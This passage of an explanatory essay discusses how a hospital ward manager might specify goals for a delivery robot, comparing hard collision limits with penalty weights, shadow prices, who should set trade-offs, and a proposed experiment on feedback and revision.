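| 3 | 84.6 | 5.8 | Within it |
| 4 | 90.0 | 5.0 | Within it |
| 9 | 110.0 | 3.3 | Below it, so the limit looks too loose |

Her limit of 3 passes the check, but so would any limit from about 2.8 to 5.8. The check can therefore catch a large mistake but can't identify the best limit. At her true rate of 5, moving the limit from 3 to 4 would gain her the equivalent of less than half a delivery a week. She can reasonably keep 3, which also spares the patients a collision.

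If she had set the limit at 9 because the last robot had 12, learning that a stricter limit would sacrifice little performance would give her a reason to tighten it. If she had set it at 1 because she promised that to patients' families, a large loss of performance would not show that she was wrong, and she should record the promise as her reason for keeping the limit.

She should also record any revision, including the old and new limits, the shadow price and who asked for the change. Ramirez and colleagues point out that anyone can see when a designer relaxes a stated limit, while lowering a penalty coefficient can pass for ordinary tuning. But nobody can see that a limit was relaxed if the hospital keeps only the final number. The hospital also needs to repeat the procedure when the robot moves to a different building, because the shadow price will change.

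The trade-off questions may work better after some practice. Anderson and Clemen, in *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments*, propose that people first apply values supplied by the analyst to an unrelated problem, then use the same method on a familiar decision, and then turn to the real one. The ward manager could start with a made-up courier for whom one broken parcel is as bad as five late ones, and move on to her staff rota before she considers the robot. Anderson and Clemen tried this with two managers of oyster habitats, whose weights appeared free of the prominence effect. Two people are too few to show that the training caused this, but the training takes little effort to try.

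### When to ask for a weight instead

A weight is the better input when somebody already knows the exchange rate. If electricity costs the hospital €0.30 per kilowatt-hour and a delivery is worth €20, each kilowatt-hour should count as 0.015 deliveries. A limit on electricity would not help and could stop the robot from making a valuable delivery late in the week. Hayes and colleagues make the same point about goods traded on an open market, where prices supply the weights.

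Weights also make sense when every reduction in harm is worthwhile. A robot with only a limit of 6 collisions gets no credit for reducing them to 4. Designers can combine the limit with a penalty. Suppose the manager counts each collision as a loss of 5 deliveries and has also promised never to exceed an average of 6 collisions. In the first ward, the penalty alone leads the robot to 4 collisions, so the limit has no effect. In the ward with long corridors, where the robot makes 50 + 40√c deliveries, the penalty alone would lead to 16 collisions, and the limit holds it to 6. With the limit alone, the robot would have 6 collisions in both wards.

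With this combination, the manager has to supply two numbers instead of one. But she can state a promise as a limit and a trade-off as an exchange rate, and she no longer has to convert either into the other.

### Who can answer which question

Engineers can say what the robot can achieve and how many deliveries would be lost under each limit, but they have no special knowledge of how bad a collision is. Hayes and colleagues object that an engineer who writes a single reward is guessing the preferences of the people responsible for the decision, such as a government that manages a reservoir. Engineers may also want a particular product to succeed. Montibeller warns that people can raise or lower weights to favour an option they already like, so the hospital should hide the suppliers' names when it shows the manager the options.

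Patients and nurses know what it is like when a robot runs into someone, so they can say which kinds of contact should count and what risk they would accept for faster medicine deliveries. But a patient who gets no deliveries bears the risk without the benefit, so her answer measures something different from the manager's, and averaging the two would hide the disagreement. In the reservoir example, farmers downstream want stored water, while people on the shore want to avoid floods. Hayes and colleagues suggest presenting the possible policies to a council or government that can decide for everyone.

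A regulator can set a minimum standard for all hospitals and compare the shadow prices the hospitals report. Regulators rarely know enough about individual buildings to choose the best balance for each, and the law may forbid them to consider cost. They may also be unable to publish the weights they believe in. Montibeller helped Britain's environment department build a tool for ranking threats to animal health. Policy makers gave public health more weight than animal welfare, trade or wider society, but the finished tool used equal weights because unequal ones would have been politically hard to justify.

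### An experiment to separate limits from feedback

A direct test could start from the study by Chen, Truong and colleagues, in which 21 online workers chose AI-generated magazine covers that balanced realism against vivid colour. The workers adjusted soft targets and hard limits in one version, and ranked covers or chose between pairs in others. By the second round, they came closer to the assigned goal with targets and limits than with full rankings or pairs, and they trusted the method more. But they rated it as harder work, at 3.75 out of 5 compared with 2.25 to 3.00 for the other methods.

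This is evidence against the idea that limits take less effort, although the study did not include weights. The measure of success may also have favoured limits, because Chen, Truong and colleagues calculated it with a formula built from targets and limits.

In Chen, Truong and colleagues' most useful comparison, people adjusted targets and limits in both versions, but only one version showed them what they might gain by loosening a limit. For people who saw this, a good option first appeared 80% of the way through their session on average, compared with 62% for the others. The researchers interpret stopping sooner after a good option appears as confidence, but their measure also depends on how early that option appears. A person who finds a good option in round 8 and stops in round 10 scores 80%, while one who finds it in round 1 and stops in round 2 scores only 50%, despite stopping sooner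 after finding it.

An experiment with the delivery robot could vary both the kind of number and the feedback, as the four-group comparison in an earlier section does. That design left open how to give people a goal without giving them the answer, but they could learn the goal from experience. Each participant would watch 20 simulated weeks and receive pay after each one, without seeing the formula. Everyone would earn 10 cents per delivery. Half would lose 50 cents for every collision, which cancels the pay from five deliveries. The other half would lose €2 for each collision beyond the third, which works like a duty to have no more than three.

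Participants would then state a penalty or a limit for the adjustable robot, either once or with up to five revisions after seeing the results, which makes eight groups. Every group could reach its best setting, because on this robot's smooth curve a penalty of 5 leads to 4 collisions and a penalty of 5.8 leads to 3. The researchers would measure how much pay each person's number cost compared with the best setting.

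Suppose people who trade each collision against a fixed number of deliveries lose the equivalent of 3 deliveries when they set a penalty once and 5 when they set a limit once, but only 1 with either after feedback and revision. A study that compared only penalties set once with revisable limits would show a drop in loss from 3 to 1, which would make limits look better even though the improvement came entirely from the feedback. The full design would also show whether penalties work better for people who have learned a fixed trade-off and limits for people who have learned a duty.

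The researchers would need about 125 people per group, or 1,000 in all, to reliably detect that feedback helps one kind of number more than the other by half a standard deviation. They could also test two of the predictions by randomly varying the number already in the answer box and the direction of the trade-off question. Half of those who revise could also see the shadow price, to test whether this helps more than seeing the outcomes alone.

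Several practice rounds would be important, because after a single trial researchers could mistake unfamiliarity with one kind of question for a lasting disadvantage. When Chen, Truong and colleagues had people use adjustable limits four times in a row, participants' scores for stopping promptly rose until they were significantly higher than with the other methods. After testing the design on online volunteers, researchers should repeat the test with engineers and ward managers, who may make different mistakes.
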